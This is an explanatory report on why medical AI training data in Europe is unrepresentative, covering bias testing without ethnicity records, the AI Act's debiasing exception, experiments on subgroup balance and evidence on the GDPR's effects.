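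A 2022 project on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, included 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents, an average of 89 per site. Its model was 33% better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target. So a site does not need thousands of patients to be useful. But many of the participants were university hospitals, which had the specialists and computers to take part. For smaller hospitals to join in large numbers, someone would probably have to supply the equipment, a standard contract and a few days of a technician's time.

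## Can developers test for bias without data on ethnicity?

Suppose several European hospitals have trained a chest-scan model together and want to know whether it misses tumours more often in Black patients than in White patients. For each test patient, they need the model's answer, the true diagnosis and the patient's ethnicity. British hospitals usually have all three. French and German hospitals normally lack data on ethnicity, so they can work out how often the model misses tumours overall but not in each ethnic group.

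Leaving ethnicity out of a model's inputs does not prevent bias, because other details, such as a postcode, can stand in for it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) points out that a developer needs ethnicity data even to find out which details do so. But ethnic origin is special category data, so using it requires an exception. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes the same conflict for employers. An employer that wants to check its recruitment software for discrimination often does not know its applicants' ethnicity, and in principle may not collect it.

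### Who records ethnicity?

NHS hospitals have had to record inpatients' ethnicity since 1995. Andrews, Mathur and colleagues (*BMC Medicine*, 2024) used OpenSAFELY to check the records of more than 25 million patients in England. GP records gave an ethnicity for 78.2% of patients, and adding hospital records raised this to 92.5%. People with long-term illnesses were more likely to have an ethnicity on file, so a developer who drops patients without one will test the model on a sicker group than it will be used on.

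Errors in recorded ethnicity are concentrated in the groups that a bias test is meant to protect. The recorded shares of five broad ethnic groups were each within 2.9 percentage points of the 2021 census. An error of that size hardly matters for White patients, who are about four-fifths of the population, but it would be very large for a group that makes up 4%. Individual records are also less reliable for some groups. Among patients whose latest entry was "Mixed", 32.2% had another entry that contradicted it. The Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, found in 2021 that English hospitals used the code for "other" ethnic groups too often and that minority patients' records were more likely to conflict.

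British law also makes such tests easier. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on ethnic origin to check whether groups are treated equally, if they do not use it to make decisions about particular people. Patients can opt out in writing. Developers with access to NHS records can at least expect to find ethnicity there, and to have a legal exception that lets them use it for these tests.

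France's national health database has no ethnicity field. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could use objective facts such as a person's name, geographic origin or earlier nationality, but could not be based on ethnic origin or race. French surveys therefore usually ask where people and their parents were born. Researchers can record ethnic origin in a particular study if they can justify it, but a company that wants to use 200,000 existing scans would still lack that information for them.

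German hospitals have no standard field for ethnicity either. Official statistics there count people who immigrated or whose parents did, which puts a Dane and a Nigerian in the same category and leaves out a Black German whose family has lived in the country for three generations.

### Why many countries keep ethnicity out of their records

Governments have used records of ethnicity and religion to find people and kill them. The German census of 1939 asked whether each of a person's grandparents was Jewish. In occupied Paris, the police used a card file from a 1940 registration of Jews to arrest about 13,000 people in July 1942. The Dutch population registers were unusually thorough and included religion, which helped the occupiers find Jews in the Netherlands. About three-quarters of the Jews there were murdered, and the registers were only one reason the share was so high. Many of the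 people in the registers had given their details to a democratic government years before the invasion.

More recent cases are less extreme but show that the risk remains. In 2013 a Swedish newspaper revealed that police in the south of the country had kept a register of more than 4,000 Roma, including small children. The Dutch tax authority used nationality to select childcare benefit claims for fraud checks, and the data protection regulator fined it for this in 2021. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported that US immigration officers would get access to the personal data, including home addresses and ethnicity, of 79 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. People who fear that their data will be used this way may avoid the doctor altogether. In a presentation, van Bekkum (2023) listed this chilling effect among the arguments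 against collecting sensitive data for bias tests, along with data breaches and unforeseen uses.

Many people in France also object to ethnic statistics on principle. The French constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion, and they think a state that sorts its citizens by race makes race more important. Critics reply that discrimination continues without the statistics and becomes harder to prove.

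Ethnicity is also often a crude substitute for what affects the model, such as skin tone in a photograph of a mole. A developer of a skin cancer model can learn more by recording skin tone itself.

These are good reasons not to put ethnicity permanently in every patient's record. They are weaker reasons not to ask a few thousand patients their ethnicity for a single bias test and delete the answers afterwards, which is roughly what the EU's AI Act now permits.

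### What does the AI Act require?

Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data used to train, tune and test high-risk AI systems. Most medical AI will count as high-risk because EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Under the Act, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market is the provider, and a hospital that uses it is a deployer.

*Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias* (Niemiec, Davis and Hauglid, 2026) explains that, under Article 10, data for medical AI must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where that matters. A company that trains a chest-scan model in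 Boston and sells it in Marseille would have to consider whether the two cities' patients, scanners and referral habits differ.

The provider must also look for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The Act does not forbid biased datasets, and it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative".

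#### When do the duties start?

For medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, postponed them by a year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Software that prioritises emergency patients is on a separate list of high-risk uses, for which the duties start on 2 December 2027.

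Devices already on the market before the deadline have more time to comply. If the company sells its first copy of the chest-scan product in July 2028, it can keep selling the same version to private clinics without meeting Article 10 until it significantly changes the design. Products meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Niemiec and colleagues take public authorities to include public hospitals. These rules give companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes, although AI products usually need updates.

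The Commission could also narrow these duties before they take effect. By August 2027 it must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit the AI Act's requirements for those products. Limiting Article 10 would be hard to justify, because the device rules address biased data only implicitly, through general requirements on safety and performance.

### The exception for bias testing

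The AI Act has an exception that lets developers use special category data to find and correct bias. It was originally in Article 10(5), and the amendments moved it to a new Article 4a. The use must be strictly necessary, and the developer must meet six conditions:

- Other data would not work. The developer has to rule out synthetic and anonymous data first.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data, and security is state of the art, including pseudonymisation.
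- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the developer documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The developer's records explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

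A company that breaks the limits on reusing sensitive data will probably also break the GDPR. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a recruiter that collects sensitive data to correct a bias and then uses them for something else, which violates both laws.

The amendments kept all six conditions but let many more organisations use the exception:

| Who wants to test for bias | Original exception | Since July 2026 |
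|---|---|---|
| Developer of a high-risk system | Covered | Covered |
| Hospital that uses a high-risk system | Not covered | Covered, but with no duty to test |
| Developer or user of any other AI | Not covered | Covered, but with no duty to test |

The Dutch equality body told Breeze, a dating app, that it could and should correct its algorithm's bias against some ethnic groups. But *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) points out that Breeze could not use the old version of the exception to do so, because dating apps are not high-risk. The new version covers such apps, and also hospital software that is not a medical device, such as a program that predicts which patients will miss an appointment.

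For medical AI, the extension to hospitals matters most. The original exception covered only a system's development, so anyone monitoring a finished product had to find an exception in the GDPR itself, according to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on recruitment software. Now a hospital that has bought the chest-scan model can check it for bias on its own patients, who may differ from those the company tested it on.

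The Commission had also proposed to require only that the use be "necessary". *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) urged legislators to keep "strictly necessary", and they kept it. In practice, this means collecting as little data as possible. Van Bekkum suggests using a sample instead of the whole dataset, so the company would probably have to limit its questions about ethnicity to some of its 200,000 patients.

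The bodies that assess medical devices and the national authorities that supervise the market have a right to inspect the training and test data. Niemiec and colleagues warn that by the time inspectors arrive, the deletion rule may have required the developer to delete the data that showed whether the model was biased. The developer would also have to ask patients again to test the next version of the model. It could keep totals, such as the number of missed tumours in each group, if they are anonymous, but an inspector could not check them against the original records.

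### Is the exception enough?

#### The legal basis

*It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025) calls the exception a legal basis for using special category data, as does the introduction to the amending regulation. Van Bekkum argues that the exception lifts only the ban in Article 9, so the developer still needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The EDPB and EDPS also say that all the GDPR's conditions continue to apply. Van Bekkum's reading is more convincing because the exception applies "in addition to" the GDPR's provisions.

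Van Bekkum finds legal obligation the most plausible Article 6 basis, because Article 10 obliges developers to look for bias. But that obligation does not start for medical devices until August 2028, and hospitals and developers of other AI have no such obligation, as Article 4a now states. A public hospital could instead rely on its public task, and a company on legitimate interests. However, patients can object to their data being used on either basis, and van Bekkum notes that if many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

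#### Collecting new data

Most developers have no ethnicity data, so they would have to collect it. Van Bekkum reads the exception as allowing this, which is probably right, because the Act lets developers "process" the data and the GDPR's definition of processing includes collection. Patients can still refuse to state their ethnicity.

It is less clear how a developer could obtain the data from someone else. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that the first draft gave data brokers no way to collect sensitive data on a developer's behalf. The final text forbids other parties from accessing the data, though van Bekkum thinks a developer may still receive data, perhaps anonymised, from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office.

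The July amendments create a similar problem for hospitals. A hospital that relies on the exception to ask its patients about their ethnicity must not share their answers with anyone else. It could tell the company that the model missed 12 of 60 tumours in one group and 30 of 300 in another, but not send the scans labelled with each patient's ethnicity that the company would need to retrain the model.

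#### Which characteristics?

Neither Article 10 nor the exception names the characteristics that a developer must check. The Act does not define "bias" or, according to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), specify how to measure it. Providers and the bodies that write technical standards have to settle these questions. However, *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that lawmakers did not want the exception to cover every conceivable bias. It doubts, for example, that the exception extends to trade union membership.

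Niemiec and colleagues defend the lack of detail, since the Act covers everything from recruitment to border control and researchers still disagree about which characteristics matter in medicine. But they also see a difficulty with strict necessity, because researchers have not agreed that developers should check ethnicity routinely, without an earlier sign that a model performs differently between groups. A cautious lawyer might ask for evidence of a gap before allowing the company to collect the data it needs to find one. Results from British or American hospitals could provide that evidence. If a similar model did worse on Black patients in London, a company would have a good argument that it needs to check in Lyon.

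### What can developers use instead?

Country of birth is the easiest substitute to defend, because French and German institutions already accept it. It is useful when the problem is language or a disease that is common in the patient's country of origin. It is a poor guide to ethnicity in families that immigrated long ago. In the 2011 census, more than half of the people in England and Wales who described themselves as Pakistani had been born in the UK. Country of birth can also suggest the wrong ethnicity, since many older French people born in Algeria are descended from European settlers.

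Postcodes are available for most patients, at least before de-identification. A developer can combine them with census figures and treat a patient from a district that is 30% Black as having a 30% chance of being Black. But a hospital's patients are not a random sample of their district. Van Bekkum makes the same objection to using area statistics to audit a Dutch system that checked student grants for fraud, because students with grants differ from their neighbours. Poverty and air pollution also vary by postcode, so a developer could mistake the effect of either for an ethnic difference. The method would not work in France, where the census does not count ethnic groups.

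Software can also guess ethnicity from names. This works fairly well for South Asian names in Britain but badly for Black Caribbean patients, who often have the same surnames as White British ones. Scans can reveal ethnicity too. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022 that AI could identify American patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, scoring 0.91 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Nobody knows whether a model trained on American racial categories would do as well in Germany, and checking would require the missing ethnicity data. Guessing ethnicity does not avoid the law either, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact are also special category data.

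Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller than it is. If the mistakes in the guesses are unrelated to the model's own mistakes within each group, then:

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of patients labelled as group B who are actually in group B, and b is the same share for group A. In an invented example, a model misses 20% of tumours in group B and 10% in group A. The labelling software correctly labels 80% of group B and mislabels 5% of group A as group B.

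| Group B's share of patients | a | b | Measured gap (true gap: 10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 98% | 6.2 points |
| 2% | 25% | Over 99% | 2.4 points |

The software performs the same in both rows. But when group B is small, most of the patients labelled as B actually belong to A, so the measured gap shrinks by three-quarters. A developer who found a gap of 2.4 points might reasonably but wrongly decide it was too small to investigate.

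A company can avoid guessing patients' ethnicity by recruiting a voluntary test panel, in which patients from different groups state their ethnicity and agree to the use of their scans in a test. Self-reported labels are the most accurate available, but volunteers may not be typical of their group. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* concludes that self-reported ethnicity is a complete answer only if the sample is reliably representative.

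Panels also tend to be small. If a model finds 42 of 50 tumours in one group, its measured detection rate is 84%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. Ferrara (2026) shows in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that standard measures often indicate bias where there is none in small groups, particularly when developers divide patients by several characteristics at once, and that fixed thresholds can miss real gaps in larger groups. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and make clear when there are too few people to draw a conclusion. A company could recruit through cancer clinics to get more tumours per volunteer, but it would then learn less about false alarms in healthy people.

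Statistics offices may offer a better compromise. In the Dutch student grant case, the auditors at first had no data on students' origins and could test only for other kinds of bias. Statistics Netherlands then matched the students to its own records and returned only grouped figures, which showed that the system had selected students with a non-European migration background more often. If national law allowed the matching, a hospital could ask for the same service, and neither the hospital nor the developer would learn any patient's origin from it. But the office can use only the data it holds. In Germany, that would be migration history, so a Black German patient whose family has been there for three generations would be counted with the White majority.

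## How much do these gaps harm the models, and how much is due to the rules?

A shortage of women or older people in a training set harms them only if the model then makes more mistakes about them. Whether the GDPR caused the shortage is a separate question, because a gap caused by a consent rule may affect a model much less than one that has nothing to do with the law.

Researchers can measure the harm from these gaps fairly directly by training the same model several times, varying a group's share of the training data. Finding the cause of the gaps is harder, because researchers can't observe what data Europe's hospitals would provide without the GDPR.

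### Changing a group's share of the training set

The best-known experiment of this kind tested the effect of sex imbalance in training data. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise 14 diseases using images from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They set the share of women in the training set at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, kept the number of images constant, gave both sexes the same number of cases of each disease, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

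Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even when the minority sex made up a quarter of the training data, its results, averaged over all the diseases, were significantly worse than with a balanced set. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on men as one trained only on men. The researchers attribute the worse results for the underrepresented sex to structural differences between male and female chests.

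Newer experiments suggest that a group's share of the training data often matters less than this. Ceccon and colleagues used the same X-ray collection and a set of skin photographs. They either removed patients from the disadvantaged group or relabelled some of its sick patients as healthy, then compared the share of sick patients the model detected in each group.

| Change to the training data | Gap between men and women (X-rays) | Gap between light and dark skin (photographs) |
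|---|---|---|
| None | 1 point | 9 points |
| Everyone in the disadvantaged group removed | 6 points | 11 points |
| 20% of its sick patients labelled healthy | 9 points | 16 points |
| All of its sick patients labelled healthy | 48 points | 28 points |

Removing every woman from the data widened the gap by five percentage points, but mislabelling a fifth of the sick women widened it by eight. Removing the photographs of dark skin made no statistically significant difference, but they made up only 14% of the original set, and the model already did worse on dark skin. Raising their share to 50% might still have narrowed the gap.

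Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to explain why the results vary so much. They took models already trained on a random sample of the data and trained them further on 11 versions of each dataset, raising a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On chest X-rays, the model did equally well on old patients whether all or none of the extra images showed old patients. On skin images, accuracy for one source of images was almost 10% lower when none of the extra images came from that source.

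Their explanation is that a model turns each image into a list of numbers and bases its answer on those. If old and young patients with the same disease get similar numbers, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other. If the numbers differ, the model needs examples from both. For two models that differ only in the group's share of the extra training data:

difference in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

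ε (unrelated to the ε of differential privacy) measures how far apart the two groups' numbers are among patients with the same diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is 0.02 and the two models differ by one percentage point overall, the group's accuracy can differ between them by at most five points. The proof assumes that only the model's last layer changes. When Alloula and colleagues trained whole models from scratch, they saw the same pattern, but errors were up to ten times as sensitive to a group's share. This may be why Larrazabal and colleagues, who also trained whole models, found a clearer effect.

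Image type usually mattered more than patient demographics. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race hardly changed accuracy, while balancing it by X-ray view or procedure raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. A contract that excludes a hospital with different equipment may therefore harm a model more than one that shifts the ratio of men to women. However, the patient groups were broad, and a result for White and non-White patients is weak evidence about patients of South Asian origin.

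The effect probably varies between organs too. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from 1.3 million images of tissue samples. The models scored 0.79 for skin but only 0.53 for the pancreas, where 0.5 is chance. The skin score was still 0.73 when the researchers trained on groups of patients with similar diagnoses. By Alloula and colleagues' reasoning, racial balance should matter more for a model that reads skin samples than for one that reads pancreas samples, but the study did not test this.

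### When more data does not close the gap

Suppose the chest-scan company adds 5,000 scans of Black patients and its model still misses more of their tumours than of White patients' tumours. Wrong labels are one possible reason. If radiologists missed tumours in some of those scans, those patients are recorded as healthy, and the model learns to miss similar tumours.

Adding badly labelled data could even widen the gap. When Ceccon and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of the sick patients with dark skin, including the group in training left a gap five points wider than leaving it out. The result varied so much between runs that it could be chance, and women in the X-ray collection still benefited from being included despite equally bad labels. The finding does little to justify excluding anyone, but it is a good reason to pay a specialist to check the labels before buying more scans.

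Unequal care produces errors of this kind on a large scale. Cross and colleagues note that poorer patients get fewer diagnostic tests for some chronic diseases. In the records, a patient whose disease was never tested for looks the same as a patient without it, and collecting more of those records repeats the error. They also report that doctors diagnose melanoma at a later stage in people with darker skin. Photographs from clinics will therefore contain few early tumours on dark skin, which are the most important ones for a model to recognise.

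Some groups are also harder to diagnose. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested a model on three X-ray collections and found that it did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were less common in the training data. It also did worse on women than on men. The paper links these gaps to each group's share of the training data. But older people often have several conditions visible on one X-ray, which would make the task harder even if they were well represented. Comparing one trained model's results across groups cannot separate the two explanations.

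Alloula and colleagues could separate them better because they varied each group's share of the training data. Patients with support devices, such as tubes, made up less than 20% of their X-ray model's initial training data, yet adding more of these patients did not reduce its errors on them. Some of the groups on which a model did worst also gained almost nothing from a larger share.

Extra data does help in other cases, even when it is artificial. *FairGen* (2026) added generated images to the training data, and in one comparison the model's score for male patients, who had lagged behind, rose from 0.71 to 0.74. The gap narrowed mainly because results improved for the lower-scoring group, without a matching loss for the higher-scoring group.

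### Models tested on patients from elsewhere

Delphi-2M is a useful test because its training data are known to be unrepresentative. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which predicts more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses, sex and habits. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants, who are richer, better educated and more often White than the British population. They then applied it, without adjustment, to the records of 1.93 million people in Denmark, where its average score was 0.67, compared with 0.69 on later records from UK Biobank.

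That is a small drop, and part of it may be unrelated to who volunteered, because the Danish records lacked the weight, smoking and alcohol data that the model normally uses. But Denmark was also a fairly easy test. It is a rich northern European country with public healthcare, and the researchers chose people aged 50 to 80 to match UK Biobank's age range. We can infer little from this result about how Delphi-2M would perform on recent immigrants or in a poor country.

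The score also measures only how well the model ranks people by risk, not whether the predicted risks are correct. UK Biobank could recruit only people who were still alive, so deaths at younger ages are missing from its data, which distorts what the model learns about mortality.

Delphi-2M also learned from gaps in the records. UK Biobank combines hospital, GP and registry data with participants' own reports, but not every source was available for every person and period. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicts rates that are, on average, ten times as high for people who have other hospital records as for people who don't. Some of that difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think some of it reflects whose hospital records were available. Checking the participants' age, sex and ethnicity would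 not have revealed this problem.

Other models lose more performance on outside data, and the loss depends on the disease. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model that predicts complications from blood tests. It scored 0.74 on its own test patients and less on two outside datasets, one of them MIMIC. Its predictions for kidney disease, with scores of 0.69 and 0.67, were among those that transferred best.

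A model may score lower at a new hospital because the patients there are harder to tell apart, so a lower score does not prove that the training data harmed the model. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Houterman (2026) measured how closely each new patient resembled the patients a model had learned from. In several tests the model seemed to do badly at the new site overall, but once the researchers accounted for differences between the patients, it did as well for some groups as it had originally. Their method does not require sharing the original records, so hospitals could use it even where an agreement forbids sharing.

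### What would show that the rules are responsible?

In the invented example used earlier to explain the selection formula, group B makes up 10% of the target population but 5.9% of the dataset. Its share of the dataset would have been 8.6% if its records had been as likely as everyone else's to get through sharing, consent and de-identification. Rules and contracts could therefore explain at most 2.7 of the 4.1 missing percentage points, or about two-thirds. That fraction would be lower if some hospitals had failed to share data because they lacked staff or money.

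Calculating this for a real dataset requires knowing who would have been in it under different rules. Researchers can estimate that by comparing periods, countries or consent regimes. A comparison over time is weak by itself, because the pandemic began less than two years after the GDPR took effect. Economists therefore often use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Europe after − Europe before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

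Suppose people over 80 fall from 12% to 9% of the patients in European training sets after a new rule, and from 12% to 11% in a country without the rule. The rule's estimated effect is −2 percentage points. This estimate is right only if, without the rule, the share in Europe would have fallen by the same amount as in the other country.

An EU directive had restricted the use of health data since the 1990s, so comparing the years before and after 2018, when the GDPR took effect, measures what the GDPR added, not the full effect of data protection law. UK Biobank recruited its unusually healthy volunteers between 2006 and 2010, well before the GDPR.

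Comparisons of consent regimes are the closest available evidence because they show who ends up in the data. The Australian trial that randomly assigned mothers to opt-in or opt-out letters is strong evidence that requesting opt-in consent can change a dataset's composition, but it cannot show how often the GDPR leads hospitals to request it.

### Research before and after 2018

Most studies of the GDPR's effects measure what companies did, and several concern drug development. The economists Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao compared drug companies by how much they had relied on European trial sites before the GDPR. The companies that had relied on them most ran about 18% fewer mid-stage trials afterwards, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines*. Small firms lost more partnerships than large ones. The affected firms also enrolled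 fewer patients, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025).

The design is fairly convincing because it compares companies in the same industry at the same time. But drug trials recruit new patients, who normally have to consent regardless of data protection law. A company that wants 200,000 old scans faces different obstacles.

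*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) reports a larger effect. Drug and biotechnology companies subject to new privacy laws were spending about 39% less on research and development by the fourth year. These laws include South Korea's and Japan's as well as the GDPR, as ITIF's *The Relationship Between Data Protection Regulation and Biopharmaceutical R and D* (2025) explains. For the GDPR, the fourth year was 2022, so the estimate depends on the pandemic having affected the spending of European companies and their competitors similarly. That is doubtful in an industry that was making vaccines.

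*Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California* (Yom-Tov and Ofran, 2022) examined 249,387 clinical studies registered between 2011 and 2021. After May 2018, early-stage trials grew faster in countries without comparable data protection laws, while the main registry showed no significant change in the GDPR countries or the United States. Observational studies, in which researchers do not assign a treatment, are the closest match to training on patient records. They grew by 14% in countries with data protection laws and by 48% elsewhere.

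Yom-Tov and Ofran say they cannot prove that the laws caused this. Turkey and Egypt, which had some of the largest increases, may have been expanding their research anyway. Yom-Tov and Ofran also count the United States as a country with data protection because of a Californian law that took effect only in 2020. They found no change in the trend of published papers.

Companies in general also began to hold less data. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used records from a cloud-computing provider and found that EU firms cut data storage by 26% and processing by 15% relative to similar American firms. The records run from 2015 to 2021, according to NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU’s Data Privacy Requirements*. Some firms may have deleted only files they never used. Hospitals have less freedom to delete records because they need them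 to treat patients.

All these results concern the amount of research or data, not which patients are in it.

### Finland and Ireland

Studies of individual countries are more useful because they deal with patient records, and they point to national law more than to the GDPR. In *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*, Brück, Sanmark and colleagues (2024) counted the permits that Finnish university hospitals granted for research on existing records. The yearly median was 152 in the two years before the GDPR and 131 in the two years after. But the number rose from 121 in 2018 to 138 in 2019, and the researchers found no conclusive effect.

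Permits fell much further after Finland's own act on the secondary use of health data, which added paperwork and fees and made secure processing environments compulsory. If the earlier trend had continued, the hospitals in the analysis would have granted about 587 permits in 2023. They granted 234, and the national authority, Findata, granted the equivalent of about 78 more. Brück and colleagues estimate the shortfall at 47%. Permits for other kinds of medical research did not fall at the same time, which suggests that the act caused the drop.

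The estimated shortfall of 47% is probably too high. One Findata permit covers 2.2 to 2.6 university hospitals on average. Brück and colleagues adjust for this when they compare yearly totals, but not when they estimate the shortfall. The same adjustment would reduce the estimate to between 26% and 31%. Researchers may also have started to apply for fewer, larger permits to avoid paperwork.

Brück and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey of 430 doctors, in which 79% said that getting a permit had become more complex, 64% that their costs had risen, and 42% that they had not started a study because of such problems. People with complaints are more likely to answer such a survey, so the percentages may not apply to all Finnish researchers. The survey still helps explain why the number of permits fell, which the permit counts alone don't show.

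Fewer permits do not necessarily make the data less representative. A Finnish study that gets a permit can still include nearly every eligible patient, because it does not need their consent. The harm is that some models are never built, or that only well-funded teams can build them.

Ireland's rule affects who is in each dataset. Regulations introduced in August 2018 require either explicit consent or a special exemption for health research on identifiable data. *What GDPR and the Health Research Regulations (HRRs) mean for Ireland*, a legal analysis, explains that the GDPR allowed Ireland to add this condition but did not require it. A companion article with the same main title reports that a breast cancer study could include only 20% of its planned 1,987 patients, or about 400.

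A loss of 80% could cause substantial consent bias, although the figure does not show how the missing women differed from the rest. Northern Ireland would be a good comparison because it has similar patients but applies UK rules. *The Interaction of the Medical Device Regulation and the GDPR* (2022) notes that Ireland applies the research exemption much more strictly than the United Kingdom. Its legal argument that such differences make it harder to collect diverse data for medical devices is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

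### Other explanations

Poor digital records explain the worst gaps between countries better than the GDPR does. Africa supplied almost none of the datasets in the audit of papers from 2019, and the GDPR generally doesn't cover how hospitals there handle patient records themselves. Incompatible record systems also cause gaps within rich countries. Cross and colleagues point out, for example, that American hospitals may use systems from different suppliers.

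The effect of funding is harder to separate from the effect of the law. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that venture capital investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU over the past decade and 0.7% in the United States. The GDPR may have contributed to this gap. According to a summary of the same research by ITIF (2025), an American think tank, the GDPR reduced US investors' venture investment in the EU by 13%. But even if all venture investment in the EU had fallen by 13%, reversing the fall would raise it only from 0.20% to 0.23% of GDP, so most of the gap must have other causes.

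It is difficult to test how much commercial secrecy explains the gaps, because audits do not include secret datasets. If a company trained a model on patients from 30 countries without saying so, the published record would make medical AI look less representative than it is. Secrecy also gives companies and hospitals a reason to refuse data requests, and they may cite privacy because it sounds more respectable than competition. But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, since UK Biobank and ADNI share their data widely and are also unrepresentative.

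Some gaps arise because suitable participants are hard to recruit. Arias-Duart and colleagues list the GDPR as one obstacle to collecting data in Spain, alongside slow ethics committees, strict entry criteria and a shortage of willing participants. Their project on age-related disease had trouble finding older people without the disease being studied, a shortage that changing the GDPR would not fix. The healthy comparison groups were therefore younger than the patients, and a model trained on this data might learn to recognise old age instead of illness.

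Hospitals' caution is the explanation most closely tied to the rules. *Landscape analysis of available European data sources amenable for machine learning* surveyed holders of European health data for a project on rare diseases. It estimated that the holders of only 14% of electronic medical record databases were immediately willing to share data, with a plausible range of 6% to 28%. The highest estimate was 19%, for genetic databases. These figures do not show whether the holders feared the law, lacked staff or saw no benefit.

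If a hospital refuses to share data because its lawyer wrongly believes that the GDPR forbids it, a before-and-after study would count the refusal as an effect of the GDPR. In a sense that is correct, since the hospital might have agreed without the law. But the remedy would be clearer guidance, of the kind Bavaria lacks, rather than a weaker law.

### The United States as a counterexample

American datasets are also unrepresentative, although the GDPR does not normally apply to American hospitals. For example, training data is concentrated in California, Massachusetts and New York. A dataset from a single organisation is a better test because it avoids most of the other stages at which patients can be lost from the data.

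The tissue samples that Chen, Verma and colleagues studied came from Mount Sinai, a group of hospitals in New York City. An ethics board waived consent, the researchers used their own institution's records, and they included every routine diagnostic slide that the hospitals had digitised. The patients still differed from the city's residents:

| Group | Share of patients with known race or ethnicity | Share of New York City residents | Representation ratio |
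|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.7% | 30.7% | 1.42 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 22.8% | 28.7% | 0.79 |
| Black | 17.5% | 20.0% | 0.88 |
| Asian | 8.9% | 15.1% | 0.59 |

By these figures, a White New Yorker was about 2.4 times as likely as an Asian New Yorker to be in the dataset. In Geneva, where the hospitals asked for consent by post, Swiss patients were 1.6 times as likely to be included as foreign ones. The two ratios are not fully comparable, because Geneva's is based only on people who were already patients, while New York's is based on comparing patients with all residents.

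Unequal access to care may explain part of the New York gap. Age may also explain part of it, since older New Yorkers are more often White and older people have more biopsies. Mount Sinai's location matters too, and race or ethnicity was unknown for 19% of its patients. The project needed no consent form and no contract with an outside developer, so these cannot explain the gap.

The American evidence therefore shows that a skewed European dataset is not necessarily the GDPR's fault, and repealing the GDPR would be unlikely to produce representative data. European rules may still do harm. The United States has its own privacy law, ethics boards and access agreements, so the American evidence does not show what happens without rules. A consent rule can also widen an existing gap, because the selection formula multiplies the chances at each stage. If Mount Sinai had needed consent, and White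 patients had been 1.6 times as likely as Asian patients to give it, White New Yorkers would have been nearly four times as likely as Asian New Yorkers to be in the data.

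## Will the European Health Data Space make training data more representative?

A European hospital can currently refuse a company's request for 200,000 chest scans, even if sharing them would be lawful. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) sets up the European Health Data Space (EHDS), which will require most EU hospitals to supply data for projects that a public body has approved, starting in March 2029. In the selection formula, this mainly affects the chance that a hospital shares a record and the chance that the rules on consent or objection permit its use.

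### Which data must hospitals supply, and from when?

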